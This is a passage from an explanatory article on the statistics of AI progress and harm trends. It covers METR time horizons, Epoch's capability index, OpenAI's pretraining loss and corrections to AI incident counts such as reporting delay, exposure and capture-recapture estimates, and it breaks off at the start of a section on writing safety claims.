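With *t* for the human time and *H* for the horizon, the curve in step 3 is

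log-odds of success = b × log₂(H ÷ t)

where b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and a b of 0.6. An eight-hour task is two doublings longer, so the log-odds are −1.2 and the chance of success is 23%. For a 30-minute task it is 77%. The same model's 80% horizon is only about 24 minutes, so a headline figure can shrink fivefold if the writer asks for more reliability.

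The curve describes an average over tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its horizon at the time was about two hours and 17 minutes.

### Doubling times and start dates

For any two models, the formula is

doubling time = days between releases × ln 2 ÷ ln(later horizon ÷ earlier horizon)

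METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Here is the calculation from two earlier OpenAI models:

| Starting model | Horizon | Days to Opus 4.5 | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 986 | 91-fold | 151 days |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 minutes | 560 | 64-fold | 93 days |

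Starting the trend 14 months later cuts the doubling time by more than a third, because the horizon barely grew between the two OpenAI models.

METR fits its own trend lines to many models, so its figures depend less on any one model, but they still depend heavily on the start date. The doubling time is 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 (95% confidence interval 107 to 161) and 89 days since 2024. At those rates, horizons grow 3.6-fold, 6.9-fold and 17-fold a year. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, they would reach about 19, 37 and 92 hours one year later.

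The November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used a new set of tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is now roughly 3.6 months. A working week is closest to the middle prediction, but the comparison is rough because the tasks changed.

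Faisal also writes that the original chart showed a doubling every four months, as does Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but the original figure was about seven months. The four-month baseline makes the 3.6-month doubling time look like little change, when the pace has nearly doubled from the original figure.

### When the tasks change

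In January 2026 METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a description was confusing or a model could cheat. It then re-estimated 14 models, including these:

| Model | Old estimate in minutes (95% interval) | New estimate in minutes (95% interval) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
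| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

The estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, which made the trend line steeper. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although no model had changed. METR describes this as 20% more rapid progress, but 20% is the fall in the doubling time. The number of doublings per year rose by 26%, from 2.2 to 2.8.

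METR changed its testing software at the same time, but three models tested on the new tasks each had almost the same time horizon with the old and new software. Most of the revision therefore came from the choice of tasks and from chance. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR could not retest the three oldest models and kept their old values.

Long tasks are the main weakness. The new set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but people had completed only five of them under timed conditions, so the other 26 lengths are estimates. When a model succeeds at nearly everything in the set, a handful of these tasks determines where its curve crosses 50%, so choices in the analysis matter more. METR (2026) found that correcting a curve-fitting mistake lowered recent horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on early ones. A 20% cut would bring Opus 4.5 down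 to 256 minutes. By May 2026, METR warned that the task set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so it badly needed the much longer tasks in the November update.

Errors in the human completion times affect the horizons more than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis treating those times as uncertain. A plausible systematic error could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. But doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version, because multiplying all the horizons by the same number doesn't change their ratios. An error that grows with task length could make the doubling time wrong too. This could happen if METR's testers were stronger on the harder tasks, for example, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test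 it.

Multiplying the human time a task takes by the same factor may not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that tasks became hardly any harder for AI between about two and 30 minutes of human time. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models moved through the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so a trend that starts in 2024 would overstate progress.

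One way to test this is to start the trend from a model above the stretch. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes, February 2025) to Opus 4.5, the doubling time is 113 days. From o3, released seven weeks after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it is 158 days. Both are shorter than 196 days, but the gap between them shows how much a two-model trend depends on the choice of starting model.

Even a correct horizon applies only to tasks like METR's, which are self-contained and have answers that software can check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At 80% reliability, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as those implied by the companies' figures. Naam converted the benchmark-based horizons from another index, so the exact multiples are doubtful, but the conversion alone is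 unlikely to explain such a large gap.

### Epoch's index and its missing zero

The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from exam statistics. Each AI model has an ability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise with ability:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

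A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks.

As with Arena's ratings, only differences between scores matter, so Epoch has to choose where to put zero and how big a point is. It does this by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5.4 Pro then scores 158.55, according to Epoch AI, which is 5.7% more than GPT-5. If Epoch had set the two reference models at 30 and 50 instead, GPT-5.4 Pro would score 58.55, or 17% more than GPT-5, and every prediction would be the same. Claims like "5.7% more capable" or "twice as capable" are therefore meaningless on this index, but "rising twice as fast" is meaningful, because moving the zero or resizing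 the points doesn't change the ratio of two slopes.

A gain of ten points equals half the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. The formula's definition of ability determines whether the next ten points represent the same amount of progress.

Small gains are also uncertain. GPT-5.3 Codex set a record of 156.2 in February 2026, but its interval of 153.7 to 159.7 includes the previous record of 155.1. A gain this small can easily be noise, while the rise of 8.5 points in the seven months after GPT-5 is well beyond the noise. Scores being compared should also come from the same edition of the index. Epoch's table gives o3 a score of 147.1, while *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives it 149.

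### Jumps that come from the metric

Around 2022, researchers reported that large language models suddenly gained abilities that smaller ones lacked entirely. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose that a model must get all ten digits of a sum right to earn a point, and that its mistakes are independent:

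| Accuracy per digit | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |

A model's accuracy on individual digits can improve steadily while its score for fully correct answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic, the apparent jump became a gradual rise. They also made abilities appear to emerge suddenly in image models by choosing a strict enough metric.

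Jason Wei, who led the best-known paper on emergent abilities, replied that the harsh metric is often the one people care about, since a sum with nine correct digits out of ten is still wrong. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) then found jumps that partial credit didn't remove. Performance on some tasks stayed at chance until the model's error in predicting text fell below a threshold. So a sudden jump in a score is weak evidence of a sudden change inside the model, but performance on the tasks people want done may still jump while another measure improves smoothly.

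### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

The error in Du's study is pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text one token at a time. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale, and its logarithm equals the loss.

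*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI's losses and proposes that developers use loss for shared safety standards. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing major results in mathematics, according to the overfeed.news summary *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave the correct token rose from about 37% to 47%.

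METR staff then fitted a line with one bend to the data. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. The second rate is 7.1 times the first, which is the source of the claim that loss is falling "seven times faster".

The ratio is much less certain than the acceleration. Fitting a line with one bend means estimating four quantities (a starting level, two slopes and the date of the bend) from only 13 OpenAI models. An analyst who puts the bend where the data turn most sharply will also find a bigger difference between the slopes than one who fixed the date in advance. METR now puts the ratio at between four and ten, depending on the fit, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

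The ratio is unreliable mainly because its denominator, the earlier slope, is so small. If that slope were 0.035 instead of 0.022, the ratio would be 4.5, and if it were 0.015, the ratio would be 10.4. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered loss by 0.08, more than three years of progress at the earlier slope. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was then little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A comparison that started with GPT-4 would have an earlier slope close to zero, so the ratio could be almost any size.

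The slopes are more informative than their ratio. The loss would take about five months to fall from 0.76 to 0.70, where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities, at 0.156 a year, and nearly three years at 0.022 a year. The ratio also doesn't show how much ability each step brings or how long the faster pace will last.

### Is the bend real?

OpenAI measured loss on a fixed set of text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. The set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has objected that recent models train more heavily on code, so they could improve on this text faster than on language in general. Ivanov partly eases this concern in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, which found that perplexities on code, web text and other material moved closely together across 19 models with downloadable weights. Those models come from other companies, though,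 and none was tested on OpenAI's code.

OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens with GPT-4o in 2024. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if OpenAI didn't correct for the change, its later models would look slightly too weak. That would flatten the earlier slope and inflate the ratio, but it couldn't cause a bend two years later.

Model size also complicates the trend. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-5.5 in 2026, so OpenAI could reach that level a year before the bend, at a higher cost. Part of the fall since then comes from getting similar predictions from models that are practical to sell.

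gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI was simply catching up. On this account the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then released two years of accumulated research at once in March 2026. Anthropic's data partly support this. Its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the bend is less clear, and METR thinks one reason is that Anthropic's loss had kept falling beforehand. The two companies used different text, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared.

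According to Techkoll, two broader measures of ability, the ECI and METR's own capability index, show no such bend in early 2026. Three METR researchers suggest, only as a possible explanation, that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long written reasoning, and that OpenAI's models got better at this while their loss stayed the same.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki in December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but doubts its value as a limit on AI development. Loss covers only pretraining, the first stage of training. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks and learns from how well it does. Kaplan writes that this stage brought large gains in ability with almost no change in loss. According to Lorica, Anthropic's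 post also warns that a limit on pretraining would push developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, and that they could use the wait to find better training methods.

The first objection applies to the trend as well as the limit. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but Lorica gives them ECI scores of 127 and 149, a larger gap than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Capabilities therefore improved rapidly from 2023 to 2025 while OpenAI's loss stayed flat, and the "seven times" figure compares 2026 with a period when most of the gains came from sources other than lower loss.

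The warnings about reinforcement learning and waiting time matter only for the limit, because they describe how developers would respond to one. The same is true of gaming, which Ivanov raises. A cap on loss would give OpenAI a reason to make its models' numbers look worse, but it had no such reason when it trained the models on its chart, because no one had agreed to a cap yet. Ivanov's example is a model that never writes the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could be extremely capable.

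Ivanov also estimated how much progress would continue under a cap. At a fixed perplexity, the ECI scores of open-weight models rose 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. The first rate is 52% of the second (95% interval 35% to 75%). A cap would therefore at most halve the pace if the result also holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain. The share would be 42% if measured against Epoch's trend for all leading models, which is 16.6 points a year.

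### How far behind are open-weight models?

Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) puts the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) gives a lag about twice as long. The two estimates can both be right because Raschka used general benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis, while Epoch measured cybersecurity.

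The choice of models affects the measured lag as much as the choice of test does. Raschka puts the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind, even on general scores. Both of Raschka's figures compare released models, but OpenAI's loss chart includes an internal model ahead of everything the company sells. Comparing against such models would lengthen the lag.

A lag in months also depends on how fast the leaders are moving. If an open-weight model is five ECI points behind and the leaders gain 16.6 points a year, the lag is 3.6 months. If the leaders moved twice as fast, the lag would fall to 1.8 months, even though the model would still be five points behind. The trends Ivanov compares suggest that the gap is slowly widening. If open-weight models gain 13.3 points a year and the leaders gain 16.6, the gap grows by 3.3 points a year, which adds about 2.4 months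 to the lag each year.

### Where the acceleration survives

Progress in coding and mathematics sped up around 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and checked how well each predicted later results. A single straight line did poorly on three of them: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of maths benchmarks. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models fitted best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

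This result held when Epoch used only record-setting models, only major numbered releases, or daily values, which keep a burst of releases from looking like faster progress. It also holds for both METR's old and new task sets, with doubling times shorter from 2024 onwards in each (109 days and 89 days, respectively). The size of the acceleration is less certain because several other accelerating curves fitted almost as well, and Epoch declined to give a precise growth rate.

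The speed-up reached companies at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, splits the ECI by developer. OpenAI's slope roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did in late 2025. Each company sped up once, but someone who saw both changes could wrongly conclude that AI progress was now four times as fast.

The choice of models can also change the apparent cause. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew a METR chart of Anthropic's models in several ways and found that the data matched quite well with a one-off jump at the larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep.

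Epoch's fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, though Epoch had only about a year of earlier data to compare against. In WeirdML, models get five attempts to write working code without outside tools, a setting that developers have not trained for heavily. The three measures that did accelerate consist mainly of tasks whose answers software can check, which are also the easiest to use in reinforcement learning. METR's November update included some work that is harder to score. Models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

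## Correcting an incident series

Researchers can't rerun a year of incidents the way they can rerun a benchmark when the test changes, so to estimate a trend they have to correct the recorded counts. They usually correct for reporting delay first, then for exposure, rule changes and under-reporting. Each correction depends on an assumption that they can't confirm from the counts alone.

### Reporting delay

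The latest months of an incident series often look quiet because some of their incidents haven't reached the record yet. To correct for this, an analyst takes older incidents, whose reports have had time to arrive, and works out what share was on record after each lag. Then

corrected count = recorded count ÷ share normally on record by now

In this invented example, the analyst reads the database at the end of September:

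| Month | Recorded so far | Share normally on record by now | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 19 | 95% | 20 |
| August | 16 | 80% | 20 |
| September | 10 | 50% | 20 |

The recorded count almost halves in two months, while the corrected count stays level. But the correction also magnifies chance variation. The Poisson interval for a count of 10 is 4.8 to 18.4, so the interval for the corrected September figure is about 10 to 37. A month with no recorded incidents stays at zero whatever the multiplier.

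The method needs two dates for each incident, the day it happened and the day it entered the record. The shares of incidents recorded within a given delay must be calculated from older incidents only, because the recent incidents already on record are those that were recorded quickly. The delays also have to be stable. For example, after the AIID's editors worked through much of their backlog in late 2024, shares calculated from earlier years could have scaled up the counts for recent months too much.

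Abraham and colleagues applied this correction to deepfake incidents in the AIID. They found that 97.7% of incidents since 2021 were recorded within four months, and scaled up the last four months of their series, by as much as five times for the latest month. The median lag was one day, so about half of a month's incidents should be on record when the month ends, and a multiplier of about two should be enough.

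A one-day lag is also surprisingly short for a database with two incident editors. Abraham and colleagues measured the time from an incident to its report date. If that is the date of the news story, the lag leaves out the time the story took to reach the database. That can take a long time. For example, Atherton did not find the fake health adverts from 2024 until 2026.

Delays also differ between harms. The mean lag was 17 days for recent deepfakes and 170 days for self-driving cars, so an analyst can't use one harm's delays to correct for another's.

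### Exposure

With two periods, correcting for exposure only takes a division. With a monthly series, a regression can use every month at once:

log(expected incidents) = log(exposure) + a + b × time

Statisticians call the log(exposure) term an offset. Its coefficient is fixed at 1, so the model assumes that doubling exposure doubles the expected number of incidents if nothing else changes. The incident rate is multiplied by e^b each period. A b of 0.02 per month means growth of about 2% a month, or 27% a year.

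The Poisson model assumes that the variance of the counts equals their mean. Incident counts usually vary more than that, because one scandal can lead to a burst of similar cases and stories. The negative binomial model allows for this with an extra parameter, α:

variance = mean + α × mean²

For an average of 6.5 incidents a month, the standard deviation is 2.5 under a Poisson model, but 5.3 if the counts are overdispersed with an α of 0.5. An analyst who used the Poisson model on overdispersed counts would report intervals that are much too narrow and could mistake a burst of news for a trend.

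The negative binomial model's extra parameter isn't always necessary. In Abraham and colleagues' data, monthly deepfake counts had 1.85 times the variance expected under a Poisson model. For self-driving cars the ratio was only 1.2, and the Poisson model fitted almost as well as the negative binomial.

Neither model can correct a poor exposure estimate, because both treat exposure as exact. In a comparison by Mengesha and colleagues, US crash reports for automated vehicles rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million. Reports per million miles fell 42%, from 9.4 to 5.5.

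The 2025 mileage estimate depends on Waymo's share of all automated driving. Mengesha and colleagues averaged two estimates of that share, 49% and 68%. Using 49% gives about 234 million industry miles in 2025 and a 54% fall in the rate, while using 68% gives about 137 million miles and a fall of only 21%.

### A known change in rules

If a reporting rule changed on a known date, the regression can include a step:

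log(expected incidents) = log(exposure) + a + b × time + c × after

Here "after" is 0 before the change and 1 from then on, and e^c is the size of the step. Estimating it requires data from several periods on each side of the change. With only one annual total before and one after, the model can't separate the step from the trend. The step also includes the effect of anything else that happened at the same time, so a real rise in harm in the month of the change would be left out of the trend.

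The crash reports need this correction because NHTSA's new rules of June 2025 excluded many minor bumps and most duplicate reports. The rules applied for about 54% of 2025, the second year in the comparison, and Mengesha and colleagues did not adjust for them. If the new rules cut reports by 37.5%, as they did for the imaginary fleet described earlier, and crashes were spread evenly over the year, the old rules would have produced about 1,283 reports in 2025. The rate would then have fallen by 27% instead of 42%. With the lower mileage estimate as well, it would hardly have changed.

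A simpler option is to keep only the categories that the rule did not affect. Trout and colleagues did this with OpenAI's moderation figures. In 2024 OpenAI withdrew a feature that let search engines find shared chats, and it removed the existing links in bulk. Those removals made up over 80% of the moderation actions the company took on its own initiative that year. Including them would have made the starting value more than five times too high and hidden growth in the other actions.

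This option fails if the record doesn't show which category each event belongs to. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) combines aircraft accident records from 128 sources. One of them, the US National Transportation Safety Board, deleted minor cases from before 2001, so minor accidents could appear to jump in that year. The severity of 75% of the events in the corpus is unknown, so analysts can't correct for this simply by counting only serious accidents. Fatal accidents, about 21% of the total, are the most reliable group to track.

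### Estimating what two lists missed

Correcting for delay adds incidents that will be reported later. Estimating how many will never be reported takes another method, which ecologists use to count animals. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and then check how many in the next catch are marked. A large share of marked animals suggests the first catch included much of the population.

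Two incident lists can play the part of the two catches. If they contain n₁ and n₂ incidents, with m in common, the Chapman estimate is

total = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1

For lists of 100 and 200 with 40 in common, that is 101 × 201 ÷ 41 − 1, or about 494. Together the lists contain 260 different incidents, so the estimate implies that both missed another 234. The standard error is

√[(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) ÷ ((m + 1)²(m + 2))]

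which is 53 here and gives a 95% interval of 391 to 597.

The method assumes that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Two lists drawn from the same news break this assumption, because a widely covered incident is likely to reach both. Suppose there were really 500 incidents, 100 of them prominent and 400 obscure:

| | Prominent | Obscure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
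| All incidents | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| On list A | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| On list B | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| On both lists | 48 | 12 | 60 |

The lists are the same size as before, but they now share 60 incidents instead of 40. The Chapman estimate drops to 332, a third too low, and its interval of 288 to 375 excludes the true total. Incidents that no journalist covered would make the error larger, because they could not appear on either list.

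In May 2024 the AI Incident Database (AIID) held 657 incidents and a similar database, AIAAIC, held 905, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). Richards and colleagues point out that both draw mainly on news and trade media. This shared sourcing lowers an estimate of total incidents based on the overlap between the two lists. But AIAAIC also accepts "controversies", and entries that only one list would accept raise the estimate, so nobody knows which bias is larger.

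Pairing the AIID with the OECD's monitor has similar problems. Mengesha and colleagues think the two probably share many sources. They also note that the monitor's software processes articles in four-day windows, so it can record later coverage of the same event as a new entry. These duplicates lengthen the monitor's list and inflate the estimate.

Missed matches also inflate the estimate, because they make the overlap look smaller. If an analyst missed 10 of the 40 matches in the first example, the estimate would rise from 494 to 654. The FlightFinder corpus links most records by aircraft registration and date, but its software would treat "G-BYLP" and "G-BYLP (British registry)" as different aircraft. The corpus's sources may not be independent either, because almost a quarter of its records come from global compilations, which probably draw on some of the same official reports as the rest.

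Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method by estimating how many actions AI agents had taken when the logs had gaps but the true total was known. The three records were two activity logs, whose connections Theodoro cut at the same moment, and the final state of the system, which showed what the agents had changed. With all three records, the 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs, though another 23 runs had to be set aside. With only the two logs, it contained the true count in 10 of 277.

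Two news-based databases, like those two logs, tend to miss the same things. It would be better to pair a news-based list with a different kind of record, such as police or hospital files. Even then, a failed estimate may look normal. In one of Theodoro's simulations, the logs lost 20% more of the actions that left no trace in the final state. The interval then contained the true count only 19% of the time, but it was barely wider than before.

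To measure a trend, the analyst needs an estimate for each year. If the estimates are biased by the same proportion every year, the bias cancels out when years are compared. But if one database begins to copy from the other, the overlap between them grows and the estimated total falls, even if harm hasn't changed.

### When the reporting rate is unknown

Without a second list, an analyst can still calculate how much reporting must have changed to explain the whole trend:

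required growth in reporting = growth in count ÷ growth in exposure

This is the growth that would leave harm per use unchanged. To test whether total harm changed, leave out the division by exposure.

Complaints to the FBI about cryptocurrency-investment fraud, which the agency associates with AI-generated media, rose from about 42,000 in 2024 to 62,000 in 2025, a 1.48-fold increase. Mengesha and colleagues cite research suggesting that only 4.8% of fraud victims complain to a government body or the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation. Dividing each year's complaints by 4.8% gives an estimated number of victims about 20 times as large as the number of complaints, but the estimate still grows 1.48-fold.

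If the share of victims who complained rose from 4.8% to 7.1%, the number of victims didn't grow. The 4.8% comes from surveys between 2005 and 2017, so it can't show whether the share rose. But a jump of nearly half in one year would need a cause, such as a publicity campaign. Without one, at least part of the reported rise in fraud is probably real.

Reassuring trends need the same test. In Trout and colleagues' insurance report, recorded incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025. If harm per use stayed level, the share of incidents that were recorded must also have fallen by about 80%, for example from one in 100 to one in 500. Such a drop in recording seems unlikely for lawsuits over deaths, but quite possible for chatbot mistakes that journalists no longer find interesting.

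Their comparison of OpenAI's moderation figures with messages to ChatGPT is much more fragile. The ratio between them fell by only 12.5%, so an equal fall in the share of violations that OpenAI caught would explain all of it, although that share may well have risen instead.

### The deepfake study

Abraham and colleagues combined several of these corrections in a study of 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. Recorded incidents stayed near zero until 2022 and surged in 2023. But the corrected series jumped in March 2022, and in their main analysis it stayed high for the remaining 43 months. They conclude that deepfakes changed irreversibly from a dormant problem to an established one, and that this change appears in the corrected series a year earlier than in the raw counts.

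After correcting for delay, their method had four steps:

1. **Estimate exposure.** They added up the GitHub stars of eight popular deepfake tools. Each star lost half its weight every 24 months, to allow for tools going out of date.
2. **Fit a regression.** A negative binomial model predicted each month's incidents from exposure, a smooth curve over time and worldwide Google searches for "deepfake". The searches were meant to remove the effect of media attention.
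3. **Calculate "excess risk".** This was the logarithm of each month's incidents divided by the number the model predicted.
4. **Find breaks.** An algorithm looked for dates when the average excess risk changed.

#### Do stars measure use?

Stars are a poor measure of use, for the reasons given earlier, and the eight tools don't include commercial deepfake services. The half-life is also a guess. 10,000 stars gained two years ago count as 5,000 with a half-life of 24 months but only 625 with a half-life of six months.

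Abraham and colleagues also rescaled exposure to run from 10 to 100, which creates a less obvious problem. Multiplying an offset by a constant is harmless, but fitting it to a fixed range usually means adding a constant too, which distorts growth. If use rose from 1 to 10, 100 and then 1,000, the usual rescaling would give 10, 10.8, 18.9 and 100. The first tenfold increase would appear as an 8% increase, and total growth could never exceed tenfold.

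#### What "excess risk" measures

The regression includes a curve for growth over time, so excess risk shows only how far each month lies above or below that curve. If deepfakes had become steadily more dangerous, the curve would have absorbed the increase. A positive value means the month had more incidents than the model predicted, not that the risk per use was high.

The early part of the series also has very little data. The 60 months before March 2022 had fewer than 20 incidents in total, so at least 40 of those months had none. Zero has no logarithm, so those months need a substitute value, and the choice of value affects how low the "dormant" period appears.

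The small number of incidents also undermines a result about policy. Abraham and colleagues report a large, statistically significant fall in risk after a TikTok policy update in August 2020, comparing the three months before it with the three months after. At the average rates for that time, those six months would have had only one or two incidents. The same method shows an almost equally large rise after Facebook's contest to improve deepfake detection.

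#### Did the break happen in March 2022?

The date depends on the settings:

| Analysis | Main upward break |
|---|---|
| Main result, with the series split into three periods | March 2022 |
| Series split into five periods | January 2023 |
| Half-life of 6 or 12 months | February 2022 |
| Half-life of 24 months, in the sensitivity check | September 2021 |

The main result also uses a half-life of 24 months, so the last row should have reproduced March 2022. With five periods, excess risk from October 2021 to December 2022 is no higher than from 2017 to mid-2020. The break then comes in January 2023, when the raw counts surged, so the correction no longer gives a year's warning.

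The five-period version also casts doubt on the word "irreversible". Excess risk falls almost back to its long-run average from February 2025, even though the database was then recording 13.2 incidents a month, more than ever before. Abraham and colleagues do not settle whether risk had really returned to normal or the exposure estimate had grown faster than incidents.

They link the March 2022 break to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion. But Roop's GitHub page dates from 28 May 2023, 14 months after the break, according to Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. That date fits the surge in the raw counts much better.

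#### Does controlling for attention remove real harm?

Harm attracts attention. In January 2024, people searched for "deepfake" because fake images of Taylor Swift were spreading. Accidents also lead people in aviation to file more voluntary safety reports, according to research cited in *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus*.

In the deepfake model, a one-standard-deviation rise in searches is associated with 1.88 times as many incidents. Suppose deepfake harm doubles one month and the resulting scandals raise searches by one standard deviation. The model's expected count is then 1.88 times as high because of the searches alone, so the real doubling shows up as an excess of only 6% (2 ÷ 1.88 = 1.06).

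This could help explain the early break. If searches rose along with incidents in 2023, adjusting for searches would have removed part of that surge, making 2022 look worse by comparison. But the estimate of 1.88 is very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.85 to 4.2, so the data don't clearly show that searches predict incidents.

The sensitivity checks don't resolve this objection, because none of them removed or changed the search control. Abraham and colleagues varied the half-life, the negative binomial's α, the sensitivity of the break-finding algorithm and the threshold for calling a period established. They report that the split between a low early period and a high later one held under every reasonable setting. They also acknowledge that no adjustment can completely separate real growth in harm from greater vigilance.

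A better check would be to run the model without searches, and again with searches from the month before, which this month's incidents can't have caused. Interest in AI generally might also be a safer control than interest in deepfakes. The strongest test would use a record that doesn't depend on the news, such as complaints to police.

The raw count of recorded deepfake incidents rose roughly 25-fold from the period before March 2022 to the period after. Better reporting alone could explain this rise only if the database recorded no more than about 4% of comparable incidents in the early period. That is possible, since many early deepfakes circulated only on obscure forums. Tenfold growth in use combined with 2.5-fold growth in reporting could also explain it. Total harm very probably rose, but the study can't show whether or when each use of a deepfake tool became more harmful.

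### When to abstain

Some series can't support a trend however carefully an analyst corrects them, most clearly when the counts are very small. Mengesha and colleagues' software for searching incident databases gives no trend if either period has fewer than three full matches. By that rule, the AIID's rise from two to 12 entries on chatbots and self-harm isn't reliable evidence of whether harm increased or decreased.

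More entries don't help identify a trend if nobody knows how many people each one covers. The same software found 21 AIID entries on deepfake investment scams in 2025 and estimated that they involved between 23 and 970,166 victims. Mengesha and colleagues judged the trend in these scams unclassifiable.

Uncertainty in the corrections can also be larger than the trend. If each estimate could be wrong by its own factor u in either direction, and the errors are independent, the combined factor for a ratio is

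combined factor = exp(√[(ln u₁)² + (ln u₂)² + …])

For chatbots and self-harm, the uncertainty factors given earlier (2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, in each year) combine to 3.1. The estimated harm per conversation fell to 0.56 of its earlier level, and dividing and multiplying that by 3.1 gives an interval from 0.18 to 1.7. The interval is probably too wide, because the errors aren't fully independent, but taken at face value it includes both a fall and a rise in the rate.

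Declining to report a trend also makes sense when reasonable corrections give very different answers. The crash rate for automated vehicles fell by 54% with one mileage estimate, but hardly changed with another after adjusting for the new reporting rules. Averaging those results would hide the disagreement. Finding the actual mileage and counting only crashes that both versions of the rules cover would be more useful.

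Forecasts need even more caution. Abraham and colleagues fitted three standard models to the same corrected deepfake counts, and the models predicted 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 incidents a month for the following year. The 95% intervals for the lowest and highest forecasts don't overlap (0 to 6 and 12 to 21), so the average of the three, 9.3, is not a reliable compromise. The data are not enough to tell whether deepfake incidents will fall sharply or keep rising.

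## Writing a safety claim with absolute rates

Outside analysts have to make so many corrections because they lack the counts, test conditions and usage figures that companies usually have. A company can include these in the claim itself.

### Rewriting "80% fewer harmful replies"

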